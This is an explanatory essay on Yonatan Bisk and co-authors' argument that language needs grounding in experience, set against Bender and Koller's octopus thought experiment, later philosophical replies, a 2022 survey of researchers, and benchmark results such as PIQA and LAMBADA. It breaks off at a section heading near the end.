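# Yonatan Bisk's grounding argument and the debate over whether language models understand

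## What did Bisk and his co-authors argue?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and training adjusts the model until those probabilities fit the text its developers have collected. A text-only model learns only in this way, without images, actions or human feedback. Such models write fluent prose, but researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way can understand the words it produces. Some doubters argue that words get their meaning from what people see, do and share with one another, so text alone leaves out something a learner needs. They call the connection between words and what those words are about "grounding".

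One of these doubters, Yonatan Bisk, had earlier studied how much a system could learn from text alone. For his doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Unsupervised grammar induction with Combinatory Categorial Grammars* (2015), he built a system that worked out a language's syntax without examples of correct analyses, using either raw text or text with each word tagged as a noun, verb and so on. In the thesis, he already wondered how much turning an idea into a sentence depends on shared context outside language. In *Great Innovative Idea*, a 2021 post by Maddy Hunter for the Computing Community Consortium, Bisk recalled wanting to know how much a learner could pick up by "overhearing" a language, and turning to meaning once he saw "how much form and how little substance was achievable". He lists later positions in grounding, commonsense, vision and language, and embodied AI. He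 is now an assistant professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, with a courtesy appointment in robotics, and runs a lab that connects language to action.

The fullest statement of the position is *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), which has twelve authors. Bisk, Ari Holtzman and Jesse Thomason share first authorship, and the other nine include Yoshua Bengio, Joyce Chai and Mirella Lapata. "Bisk's argument" is therefore shorthand for a joint position, and outsiders can't tell which of the twelve would endorse each claim individually. The group posted a first version on April 21, 2020 and the final one on November 2, for a conference on natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds software for handling language). Between those dates, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was far larger than any model in the first version, and the final version cites it.

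### Five World Scopes

To compare learners, the authors ask what range of experience each can draw on. They call such a range a World Scope (WS) and define five, each taking in the one before:

- WS1 is the corpus: a bounded, curated collection of text. Their example is the Penn Treebank, a body of English that linguists marked up with sentence structure.
- WS2 is Internet text, in the limit "everything humanity has ever written".
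- WS3 adds perception. Touch gives content to *heavy* and *soft*, and even the sound of a voice carries sarcasm and stress that a transcript loses.
- WS4 adds embodiment: the learner takes actions in a physical or simulated world and learns from the results, as a child does with stacking blocks.
- WS5 adds social life. The learner persists through time, has experiences of its own, and uses words on people who have desires and beliefs of theirs.

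In 2020, Bisk and his co-authors placed most NLP research in World Scope 2 (WS2), where models learn from internet text alone. They illustrated what WS2 lacks with the question "Is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana?"

A WS1 learner can tell little more than that the words are common nouns for things a person can hold. A WS2 learner, which can read the whole Internet, may pick up that oranges and baseballs both roll, but Bisk and his co-authors think it unlikely to capture how the objects compare in squishiness, surface texture or size. A WS3 learner, which also has pictures and video, can begin to see that an orange deforms more easily than a baseball. It will probably misjudge the force involved, though, because people in widely available footage treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. Only the WS4 learner, which has handled the objects, can see why the question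 has two good answers. An orange is like a baseball in weight and texture, so a person can handle them the same way, but it is also like a banana because both have peels, squash under pressure and are good to eat.

The example stops at WS4. A social scope would presumably add the asker's purpose, since a juggler and a cook want different answers. In Hunter's post, Bisk retells the example as a practical question for a robot: "will the oranges be ok if I pack them under the baseballs?" That version serves the argument better because it has a wrong answer, and acting on that answer would crush the oranges. In discussing WS2 here, Bisk and his co-authors predict what text will fail to convey, but they did not put the question to a model and report the result.

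### The steps of the argument

The paper is more a roadmap for a research field than a proof. Its reasoning is spread across several sections, but most of it depends on four premises.

Bisk and his co-authors start from the claim that communication relies on shared experience. Speakers leave much of a message for the listener to fill in. In an example the paper borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, someone has written "BULL" on a fence around a field. A passer-by infers that a dangerous animal is nearby and that it lives on the other side of the fence. The word conveys this only to a reader who knows about bulls, fences and people who put up warnings. Travelers abroad also rely on shared experience when they point at objects or mime hunger to someone whose language they don't speak.

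Much of this shared knowledge is never written down, because people seldom write what they expect everyone to see and hear for themselves. The written record therefore misrepresents the world in a systematic way, which researchers call reporting bias. Bisk and his co-authors give the example of painting instructions, which assume a great deal about what must be true before and after each step. Collecting more how-to guides (the raw material of PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge that Bisk helped build) adds more instructions but doesn't supply what they all leave out.

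One obvious objection is that in a large enough collection of text, somebody will have stated almost anything. Bisk and his co-authors have a partial answer. Standard training minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p* over all the words in the training data, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Because the loss is an average, frequent patterns dominate it. Getting a once-in-a-billion-words fact wrong barely raises the loss, so rare statements have little effect on what the model learns. This obstacle is real, but it is a matter of degree. Better training or more text could shrink it, and a learner might also infer an unstated fact from many stated ones.

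Bisk and his co-authors add a premise that would make the limits of learning from text a matter of principle rather than degree. They write that much human knowledge of the physical world is intuitive and "possibly incommunicable by language", yet a listener needs it to understand language. For example, the metaphor "a distant concern" depends on the fact that faraway things have little influence on what is within reach. If some of the required knowledge cannot be put into words, no amount of text will supply it. But they make this claim only tentatively, and the fact behind the metaphor is easy to put into a sentence, as they do themselves. A defender can answer that knowing the sentence differs from having the feel for distance that a crawling infant acquires, but would then have to show that understanding the metaphor requires that feel rather than just knowledge of the fact.

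The last premise concerns the effects words have on people. Bisk and his co-authors argue that speakers can observe these effects, and that experimenting with them is key to learning them. A dictionary can define "lame" as something like "undesirable", but in their account a toddler learns the word's weight by saying "You're so lame!" and seeing what happens. Novels and online quarrels contain plenty of insults along with their consequences, so a WS2 learner can study what words did when other people used them. But it can't test its own words or look up the person it is addressing. "Don't be a fool!" may sound playful to one student and hurt another who once struggled at school, and a general archive of writing will rarely show which student is which.

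### The evidence from children

Bisk and his co-authors also draw on developmental psychology, where they find "strong evidence that children require grounded sensory input, not just speech". *Language learning with restricted input* (1981), by Sachs, Bard and Johnson, which they cite, followed two hearing brothers with deaf parents. Their mother, who cared for them almost alone, neither spoke nor signed to them. The older boy had heard language from television and, briefly, at nursery school. At three years and nine months his speech was behind his age and oddly structured. After intervention, the odd patterns disappeared within about five months. The younger boy, who at first did not speak, then learned normally with his brother as a model.

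This example is striking, but it fits the paper's fifth scope better than its third. The brothers could see, hear and touch, but they had no one who talked with them. The older boy had also learned some language, though late and imperfectly, from very little exposure.

Bisk and his co-authors also cite evidence that young children have trouble applying what they learn from books and screens to the three-dimensional world, which psychologists call the transfer deficit. *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate transfer learning from video in toddlers?* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds and two-and-a-half-year-olds watched someone put together a three-piece puzzle of a fish or a boat, either live or on video. Those who saw the video copied significantly fewer of the gestures and goals. According to *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support*, verbal cues,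 repetition and a helpful adult can all reduce the deficit. The puzzle task measured imitation rather than language. The source that Bisk and his co-authors cite on iPads is even further from language, since it examined how tablet use affects young children's fine motor development.

Research on word learning bears more directly on the social premise. A child who hears a new word could attach it to many things in view. In *Infants' Reliance on a Social Criterion for Establishing Word-Object Relations*, which Bisk and his co-authors also cite, Baldwin and colleagues (1996) studied whether infants narrow the choice by using signs of what the speaker means to refer to. *Social Brain Perspectives on the Social and Evolutionary Neuroscience of Human Language*, which Bisk and his co-authors do not cite, describes similar evidence from a comparison in which infants learned from a live speaker of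 a foreign language, while those who got the same kind of material from television or audio showed no sign of learning.

*Screen language dominance* (Forsblom, Lyberg Åhlander and Sundstedt, 2026) describes an unusual exception to the claim that no child can learn a language from television. "Stella", an autistic girl in a Swedish-speaking family in Finland, learned English from screens without any teaching, and spoke only English from the age of three to five. In the three group studies the paper reviews, only autistic children had picked up a foreign language this way. Stella's case is weaker evidence against the broader thesis, because she grew up with a body, a home and a family who talked to her, all of which could have helped her understand what she heard on the screen.

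Evidence from people blind from birth also limits what we can conclude. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that they acquire concepts strongly resembling those of sighted people, even for things that sighted people learn about by looking. Blindness does affect early speech. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind children were less likely than sighted children to say highly visual words, though no less likely to say the abstract and auditory words in the study. So a person can learn such concepts without sight, but blind children still touch, hear, move and talk with people, and nobody has studied a child who had only text.

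It is doubtful how far this evidence applies to machines. A toddler may fail to learn from a screen because of limits on attention or memory that a computer does not share, so the failure may reveal little about how much information the screen held. Children also learn from millions of words and models from billions or trillions, according to *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*. That gap is some evidence for Bisk and his co-authors, since something other than words must be helping children to learn so fast. But a learner without that help might still learn the same things by reading far more. Developmental studies describe how humans learn language, and only research on machines can show whether machines can learn it another way.

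### Three tests

Near the end of the paper, in a section with the title "Self-Evaluation", Bisk and colleagues compress their position into three slogans. Each begins "You can't learn language", and each comes with a criterion for deciding which scope a "task learner", meaning a system that learns to do some task, belongs to:

- You can't learn it from the radio, which here stands for the Internet. A learner is not in WS3 if "it can succeed without perception".
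- You can't learn it from a television. A learner is not in WS4 if "the space of its world actions and consequences can be enumerated".
- You can't learn it by yourself. A learner is not in WS5 unless "achieving its goals requires cooperating with a human in the loop".

Each of these criteria is a necessary condition for entering the scope, but Bisk and his co-authors do not claim that a system that passes one has entered it.

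The tests are also stricter than the names of the scopes suggest. A model with a camera is still outside WS3 if it could have guessed the answers from the wording of the questions, which Bisk and his co-authors warn can happen with visual tasks. Their chapter on embodiment includes agents in simulated mazes and homes, but the WS4 test excludes many of them because a programmer can list every move the simulator allows and its result. A robot arm in a real kitchen passes because its force and angle can vary endlessly. A chatbot may help researchers study social behavior in WS5 and still lack what the paper calls "social standing", which the written test does not require.

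"Experience Grounds Language" conflates a slogan with a criterion. The slogan, "You can't learn language from the radio," is a claim about the world that could turn out false, while the criterion below it is a rule for classifying systems. A text-only model fails the criterion for WS3, the level that requires perception, by definition, but that alone doesn't show whether it has learned language.

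### A weaker claim and a stronger one

The conclusion also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one is that much NLP research "targets a different goal than *language learning*", which Bisk and his co-authors say does not make the research less useful. Someone who builds a good translation system from text can agree, since the claim is about what researchers are aiming at. It is also nearly true by definition if language learning means learning through perception, action and other people.

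Bisk and his co-authors give the stronger version when they discuss WS2. They write that modeling which words occur together is, "no matter the scale", still modeling the written world, and that models of this kind "blindly search for symbolic co-occurrences void of meaning". This claim is about what text-only models can have inside them, and evidence could count against it. They also doubt that larger models and more data are the way forward, which fits the stronger version.

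They do not maintain the stronger claim consistently. The same pages grant that the context of a sentence or document offers "powerful signals for learning aspects of meaning" and leave open how deep that learning goes. The passages can be reconciled if "void of meaning" describes only the raw co-occurrences and not what a model builds from them, but the sentence reads more naturally as a judgment on the whole enterprise. Revision strengthened one claim and softened another. An earlier draft had the success of text training "deeply enriched" by research on physical and social context, while the final abstract has it "require" that research. The draft also said that doing without interaction in three dimensions "may prove insurmountable", while the final text calls it only "difficult". Their position is less clear because they do not strictly define meaning, whereas Emily Bender and Alexander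 Koller did so in their own paper that year.

The difference matters when testing the argument. Suppose a text-only model gave a thoughtful answer about the orange, handled a thousand unfamiliar questions of the same sort, and turned out to do so by tracking weight, peel and squashiness. That would be strong evidence against the stronger claim, but the weaker claim would survive because predicting text would still be different from learning a language the way a child does.

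## How does their argument differ from the octopus argument?

In July 2020, between the first and final versions of *Experience Grounds Language*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a shorter and stricter argument for a similar conclusion. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle, however much text it is trained on. Bisk and his co-authors had made the weaker claim that text would fall short in various ways.

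### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. People use forms to convey something or bring something about, and Bender and Koller call that purpose a communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. The relation contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. Understanding an expression then means recovering *i* from *e*.

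Because one expression can serve many intents, they add a step between expression and intent. Each English expression has a conventional meaning *s* that stays constant across contexts. The relation C ⊆ E × S pairs expressions with these meanings, where S is the set of conventional meanings. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener works out *s*, then uses what they know about the speaker and the situation to guess the intent *i*. If someone says that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

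M and C both pair expressions with something outside language. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contains the expressions but not what they are paired with. They conclude that it can't learn which pairs belong to either relation, however many expressions it is trained on.

### The octopus and two smaller cases

They illustrate this with a story about A and B, two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, posing as B.

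O may fool A as long as A only wants small talk. Chat about the day is mostly social, so O's replies only need to be coherent. Fluent small talk is therefore weak evidence that a speaker understands anything.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But he has noticed that these words turn up in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may be happy with the reply. Bender and Koller use this stage to show that A assumes a person wrote the message and supplies its meaning herself.

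Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. To give a useful answer rather than a stock reply, O would have to connect words to real objects and reason about a situation he has never come across, and they say he would fail. When they gave A's plea to OpenAI's GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The bear scene has proved a poor forecast. Julian Michael reported in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that the blogger Gwern Branwen had already got reasonable bear advice from GPT-3. GPT-3 also got simple sums right, which Bender and Koller had thought beyond any pure language model. But they meant the story as an illustration. In a conference chat that Michael quotes, Bender wrote that "the point isn't really whether O could fool A", and Koller maintained that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose the octopus. Their stated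 claim is only that a system trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". That is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that the tests so far were not sensitive enough. It is also little help in predicting which tasks a model will fail.

Bender and Koller use two smaller thought experiments to show what is missing from the training data. In one, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a public store of software, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and many unlabelled photos, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous. The tests are unfair because the training data never linked the words or the code to what they are about.

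### Allies with different arguments

As the photo case shows, the octopus argument is stricter than Bisk's about text alone but more lenient about what has to be added to it. For Bender and Koller, adding pictures achieves nothing unless something connects them to the words, but almost any connection is enough. They exempt models trained on reading-comprehension data from their argument because the people who built those datasets marked how one piece of text relates to another. They also allow that intents can concern abstract things such as bank accounts and file systems. A machine with no senses could therefore learn some meaning, as long as its training data recorded what people were using the words for. Bisk and his co-authors would say that such a machine still lacks most of what a speaker draws on, including a feel for weight and force and a history with other people.

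The papers also differ over quantity. Bisk and his co-authors argued partly from a trend in scores on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Three models with between 1.5 billion and 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained eight points and still missed a quarter of the items. Their case would weaken if that trend changed. Bender and Koller say the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in their paper, because it leaves out a learner that generalizes from the pairs it has seen. The open question is whether text alone can support the right generalizations.

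The account in *Experience Grounds Language* is graded, so it can also be wrong in parts. The paper predicts that a learner with hours of video will do well on "Will this car fit through that tunnel?" but fail on whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, since it has never thrown either. Both predictions can be tested. Bender and Koller, by contrast, consider the possibility that a system trained only on separate piles of text in two languages might learn to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. If it did, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but it shows that a system's success could count little against their argument.

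The two groups saw each other as allies. Bender and Koller credit Bisk's group with working out in detail how a learner with more than text could learn "more and more facets of meaning", and call this "an exciting avenue of research". Bisk and his co-authors cite *Climbing towards NLU* when they urge the field to rethink how it relates meaning to context, and they thank Bender for suggestions. But Bisk's group wants researchers to build learners that see, act and take part in social life, while Bender and Koller mostly want them to describe and test existing systems more carefully.

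### How much grounding does a learner need?

Michael accepts that something has to connect words to the world, but suspects that a small connection would help a lot. Suppose O has learned from text where every color word sits on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these words refer to. He swims up to the island, and A shows him what the ends of each scale look like. He can now use "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown the color. Michael concludes that O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender had granted in the chat that a learner with a "toe hold" could learn a lot by combining it with the patterns in language.

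A similar case in statistics is the hidden Markov model, which explains a visible sequence by a chain of hidden states. A program can often work out how those states behave without observing them, and the only step left is to match each state to its name. Michael rightly cautions that the program is given at the start the kind of process that produced the data, which helps a great deal.

Michael's best example is Java code. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, lines in which a programmer asserts that a function gives a certain output for a certain input. Bender and Koller concede that a system could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Michael replies that no special equipment is necessary, because a model predicting text already has to work out what the function returns to complete such a line.

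That seems right, and it undermines the claim that the training data contain only one half of each pair. But it weakens the Java case more than the English one, because a program's output is often text, so both halves of the pair can appear in the file. If a character in a novel asks a friend to open the window and the friend does, the text contains the request but only a description of the result.

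The toehold objection applies only partly to Bisk and his co-authors. They never denied that text teaches a good deal, but if a few examples could anchor the rest, a learner would need much less experience than their five scopes suggest. The color case works, though, because people write down how colors relate to one another, so it doesn't help with things that nobody writes down. Michael himself cites Bisk's paper on another difficulty, which is that an eavesdropper sees which events occur together but may have to intervene to find out which causes which.

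### Does the problem rest on a mistaken theory of meaning?

The symbol grounding problem, which the psychologist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, underlies both papers. Harnad asked how symbols can mean anything to a system itself if it handles them only by their shapes. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

Reto Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that language models face this problem. He argues that it arises for theories on which words get their meaning by corresponding to things. He prefers a pragmatist theory, on which meaning lies in the norms governing how a community uses its words. Those norms leave patterns in text that a model can learn. He also imagines the octopus, O, tapping a second cable, used by two islanders, C and D, who have become excellent at fighting off bears with sticks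 and talk only about that. After listening long enough, O can give A sound advice without ever having encountered a stick.

Bender and Koller have an answer to the pragmatist theory. They also quote the slogan "meaning is use", but they take "use" to mean what people do with words in the world, not how words are distributed in a text collection. Bisk and his co-authors likewise say that meaning arises when people use words to communicate. All three papers appeal to use, but they disagree about whether written traces of it are enough.

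Gubelmann addresses the philosophical problem, which he distinguishes from an engineering one, and he cites *Experience Grounds Language* as an overview of the engineering. He tells them apart by asking whether the problem would disappear if theorists thought about meaning differently. A robot that packs oranges under baseballs has an engineering problem, because it will crush the oranges whichever theory of meaning they adopt. He disagrees with Bisk's group about language itself, since his theory predicts "no principled limit" to how well language models can perform. The example of the bear experts doesn't settle that disagreement, because Gubelmann stipulates that their conversation contains everything O needs. Two experts might never mention how to grip a stick or brace against a charge, since each assumes the other knows.

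### Words can refer without experience

A different reply starts from reference, the connection between a word and the thing it names. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano even though his only real belief about him is wrong and fits Gödel better. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, by contrast, would not have said anything.

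On this view, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name has a history leading back to Peano. Likewise, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm". Philosophers call this position externalism. A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's words may refer too, if the model counts as a member of the community.

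They leave open whether it does. One reason for doubt is that a speaker may need at least a faint intention to use a word as others use it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues against them that words need such intentions behind them to mean anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to show how a model's internal states could refer. They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

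- referential grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world;
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to sights, sounds and movements that the system represents;
- relational grounding, which connects words to other words;
- communicative grounding, in which speakers settle on a shared understanding;
- epistemic grounding, which connects words to a store of facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects a system's representations to the world rather than just to other representations. It requires an internal state to carry information about something in the world and to have acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. In their view, chatbot developers provide this kind of learning when they have people rank a model's answers, partly for accuracy, and then train the model to favor the better ones, which strengthens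 the states that help it get facts right. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can do the same in limited domains such as board games.

Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems trained on form. The argument from human rankings shows that today's chatbots fall outside that claim, because their makers trained them on human judgments as well as text, but it doesn't refute the claim itself.

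Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, but their position is closer to Bisk's than this suggests. Their example is SayCan, a system in which a language model chooses steps for a robot but never learns from how they turn out. SayCan would also fall short of the fourth scope described by Bisk and his co-authors, which calls for learning from the results of one's actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that training a model on a robot's successes and failures could strengthen the model's grounding.

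A theory of reference answers part of the octopus argument, but it may not address Bisk's point about unwritten bodily knowledge. If externalism is right, O's messages may be about coconuts, and A isn't simply reading meaning into them. But Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller ask whether a system can *learn* the connection between form and meaning, while they themselves ask only whether its words have that connection. Even if O's words refer to coconuts, he still couldn't pick one out from a row of fruit.

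Bisk's point is unaffected, as a thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière shows. They imagine an untrained model whose parameters, by coincidence, exactly match those of a trained one. On their account, the untrained model's states refer to nothing, because it has no history. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained one about oranges, frisbees and bears. Reference in this sense makes no difference to what a model can do, and Bisk and his co-authors are worried about what a learner can do. This doesn't prove them right, but it means that philosophers of reference can't settle the matter for them, and that someone has to find out what the models actually know.

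### Harnad's defense of the senses

Harnad still thinks that words need grounding. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) flatly denies that ChatGPT understands, while admitting that nobody can explain how it does so well. He distinguishes direct grounding, which comes through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, in which a person learns a word from other words. Indirect grounding is "parasitic" in his view because it works only if some words are already grounded directly. Those words serve as Michael's toehold, but Harnad thinks ChatGPT doesn't have one.

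He also separates two versions of Alan Turing's test. A machine passes T2 if it can converse in writing just as a person would, and T3 if it is a robot that can also act in the physical world as a person would. In a blog post, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, he objects that meaning and understanding are questions about how minds work and about robotic capacity, so the performance of a useful tool doesn't bear on them.

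Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that linking a word to a stored image only links one representation to another. That is a fair objection to the idea that inner pictures ground words, but a weaker one to T3, since a robot that passes T3 has to deal with real coconuts. Harnad's position is therefore the closest of these to Bisk's, and it has the same gap. The robot can do things that the chatbot can't, but the dispute is over whether the chatbot's grasp of *language* suffers as a result, and defining understanding to include robotic skill doesn't show that it does.

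Bender has kept presenting the argument. She went through the octopus story in a Weights & Biases podcast interview, *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, and University of Washington slides show her teaching the paper in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

### What researchers thought in 2022

A few months before that release, language researchers were evenly divided. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in May and June of that year for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Julian Michael also wrote the octopus essay, and Ari Holtzman is a joint first author of *Experience Grounds Language*. The 327 respondents had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, and they made up about 5% of those eligible.

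One statement was that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing resources, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The next statement replaced the text-only model with a multimodal one, such as one with access to "images, sensor and actuator data", and agreement rose to 67%.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should use, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. Respondents in the United States were also much more likely to agree with the text-only statement (61%) than those in Europe (31%), and Americans were overrepresented in the sample.

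The statement about text is close to the reverse of the octopus thesis, so roughly half the field rejected Bender and Koller's claim that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, two years after they made it. The 16-point rise suggests that a sizable minority shared Bisk's view that more than text would help. But because the second statement covered both cameras and robot motors, the survey doesn't show whether those people thought a machine needs to see, to act or both.

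## How much about the world do models learn from text alone?

Before Bisk and his co-authors predicted what models would fail to learn from text, he had helped build a benchmark for it. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a system can answer questions about everyday physical tasks without experiencing the physical world.

Each of PIQA's roughly 21,000 questions gives a goal and two solutions, one right and one wrong. One goal is to separate an egg's yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong one is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. The two solutions often differ by only a word or two. Paid writers wrote the questions using ideas from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself projects, because without prompting they kept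 to obvious tools such as forks and hammers. Bisk and colleagues used a program to remove questions whose style gave away the answer.

Guessing between the two solutions gets half the questions right, and people got 94.9%. The best model Bisk and colleagues tried, RoBERTa, got 77.1% after training on 16,000 of the questions. It scored 90% when the solutions differed by the word "spoon" but only 75% for "water", which has many more uses. On "before", "after", "top" and "bottom" it did little better than chance. For example, it wrongly chose to remove a strawberry's stem by pushing a straw through from the top. Bisk and colleagues blamed reporting bias, since people rarely write that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

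### Scores since 2020

GPT-3 scored 81.0% on PIQA without any examples and 82.8% with a few examples in its prompt. Both scores beat the best earlier result, 79.4% by a version of RoBERTa, but were more than ten points below human performance. The gain was small for a model roughly 500 times the size of RoBERTa, but RoBERTa, unlike GPT-3, had trained on PIQA's practice questions. OpenAI also warned that some of the test material may have been in GPT-3's training data.

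By 2024, models that handle only text had narrowed the gap. LLM Stats' *PIQA* leaderboard lists Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE at 88.6%, Hermes 3 70B at 84.4% and Google's Gemma 2 27B at 83.2%. Microsoft had trained its model to follow instructions, though, so it isn't strictly a text-only model. LLM Reference's *PIQA* page lists a score of 96.0%, above the human score, that Baidu reported for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base in November 2026. But developers now often train models on images too, so a record score no longer shows how much models can learn from text alone.

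Open-ended problems reveal more about what a model knows than questions with two possible answers do. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reprints an example in which a model has to stack a book, some eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. One answer puts the nail on the bottle, the eggs on the nail and the laptop on the eggs. The caption credits GPT-4 with more common sense than earlier models.

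*MacGyver* (2023) compares GPT-4 with people more systematically, on problems that require unusual uses of objects. People tended to solve a problem perfectly or fail completely, while GPT-4's answers were more often partly wrong or inefficient. It sometimes proposed using a tool in a way the tool doesn't allow. People did better on problems that needed general everyday knowledge, and GPT-4 did better in specialized areas such as gardening and fishing. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, because people write manuals about fishing but seldom write down what everyone knows.

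*Global PIQA* (2025), a much larger successor to PIQA, shows how much performance depends on the language of the question. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote or checked its questions in 141 language varieties. In one part, native speakers wrote questions for their own language, often about local food or customs. The other part has the same 103 four-choice questions in 131 varieties. In tests of 2026 models, some commercial systems averaged over 90% on both parts. The best model with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the shared ones.

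Accuracy varied widely around these averages. On the shared questions, Gemma averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. In Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, no model scored above 33%, where guessing would give 25%. The physics is the same in every language, so the models may be unable to read Ekpeye well enough.

That explanation doesn't work for Lingala, where the best score was 92% on the shared questions but 72% on the local ones. The models could read Lingala but knew less about everyday life where people speak it. The local questions may also have been harder, since different people wrote them for each language. Either way, the gap only weakly supports Bisk's argument, because more writing from those places might close it.

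### What could count against the argument?

Bisk and colleagues thought it quite possible that systems trained on large amounts of web text would eventually overtake people on PIQA. Someone might match people on the test by finding a lot of similar text and training heavily on it, they wrote, "but this is very much *not the point*". In their view, knowledge should come from interaction with the world, and language should then communicate it.

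This reply is fair for a system trained specifically for the test, but it fits GPT-3 less well. It also treats the evidence unevenly. Bisk and colleagues said they were interested in models' failures as a way to advance the position that "learning about the world from language alone, is limiting". If low scores support that position, high scores must weaken it at least a little.

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes in *Language models and the ineffable* that he had expected reasoning about the physical world to require experience of it, and that the success of text-only models surprised him. But he points out that written tests can cover only knowledge that can be put into words. If a question and its answer can both be written down, a model could in principle learn to produce the answer from text, perhaps in a different way than people do.

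This seems to protect the 2020 premise that words may be unable to convey some physical knowledge. But Bisk and colleagues held that understanding language requires that knowledge, so a model without it should make some mistakes in using language, even if nobody can write the missing knowledge down. If careful testing never finds such mistakes, either models can learn the knowledge from text or understanding language doesn't require it.

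Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether language models use plausibility to interpret ambiguous sentences. In Turkish, a phrase like "the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters" doesn't make clear who ran away, but fashion models have more reason to flee reporters than bodyguards do. Karakaş wrote 40 sentences of this kind and varied which reading was more plausible. Plausibility strongly influenced how 86 Turkish speakers read the sentences, but its effect on three language models was weak, unstable or reversed.

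The largest model had only 30 billion parameters, and the people and models were tested differently. People answered a question about who did what, while Karakaş compared the probabilities the models gave to two continuations. Bisk's explanation also doesn't fit the failure well, since newspapers have written plenty about celebrities running from reporters. These models may have had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it to grammar.

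### Did larger models stop improving?

Bisk and his co-authors had argued against relying on larger and larger models, partly because scores had leveled off on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 then beat the previous best score by eight points without any examples in its prompt. With a few examples, it reached 86.4%, a gain of more than 18 points.

The examples helped because they showed that the next word must end the passage. A language model otherwise also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. With examples, even a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the 17-billion-parameter model from Bisk's comparison, so part of the apparent ceiling was due to the format of the test. Size still mattered, since the same examples made the smallest version of GPT-3 much worse and the largest about ten points better. OpenAI found that a significant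 minority of LAMBADA was probably in the training data, but estimated that this hardly affected the score.

So the LAMBADA trend was poor evidence that models had little left to learn from text. Later results do suggest that adding parameters isn't enough by itself. Gemma 2 27B slightly outscored GPT-3 on PIQA with less than a sixth as many parameters, and scores on *Global PIQA* begin to level off among open models at around 30 to 40 billion. But Bisk and his co-authors had gone further and concluded that models would need other sources, such as perception, to learn the remaining aspects of meaning. The leveling off doesn't establish that, because developers can also improve the text and the training.

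### Looking inside a model

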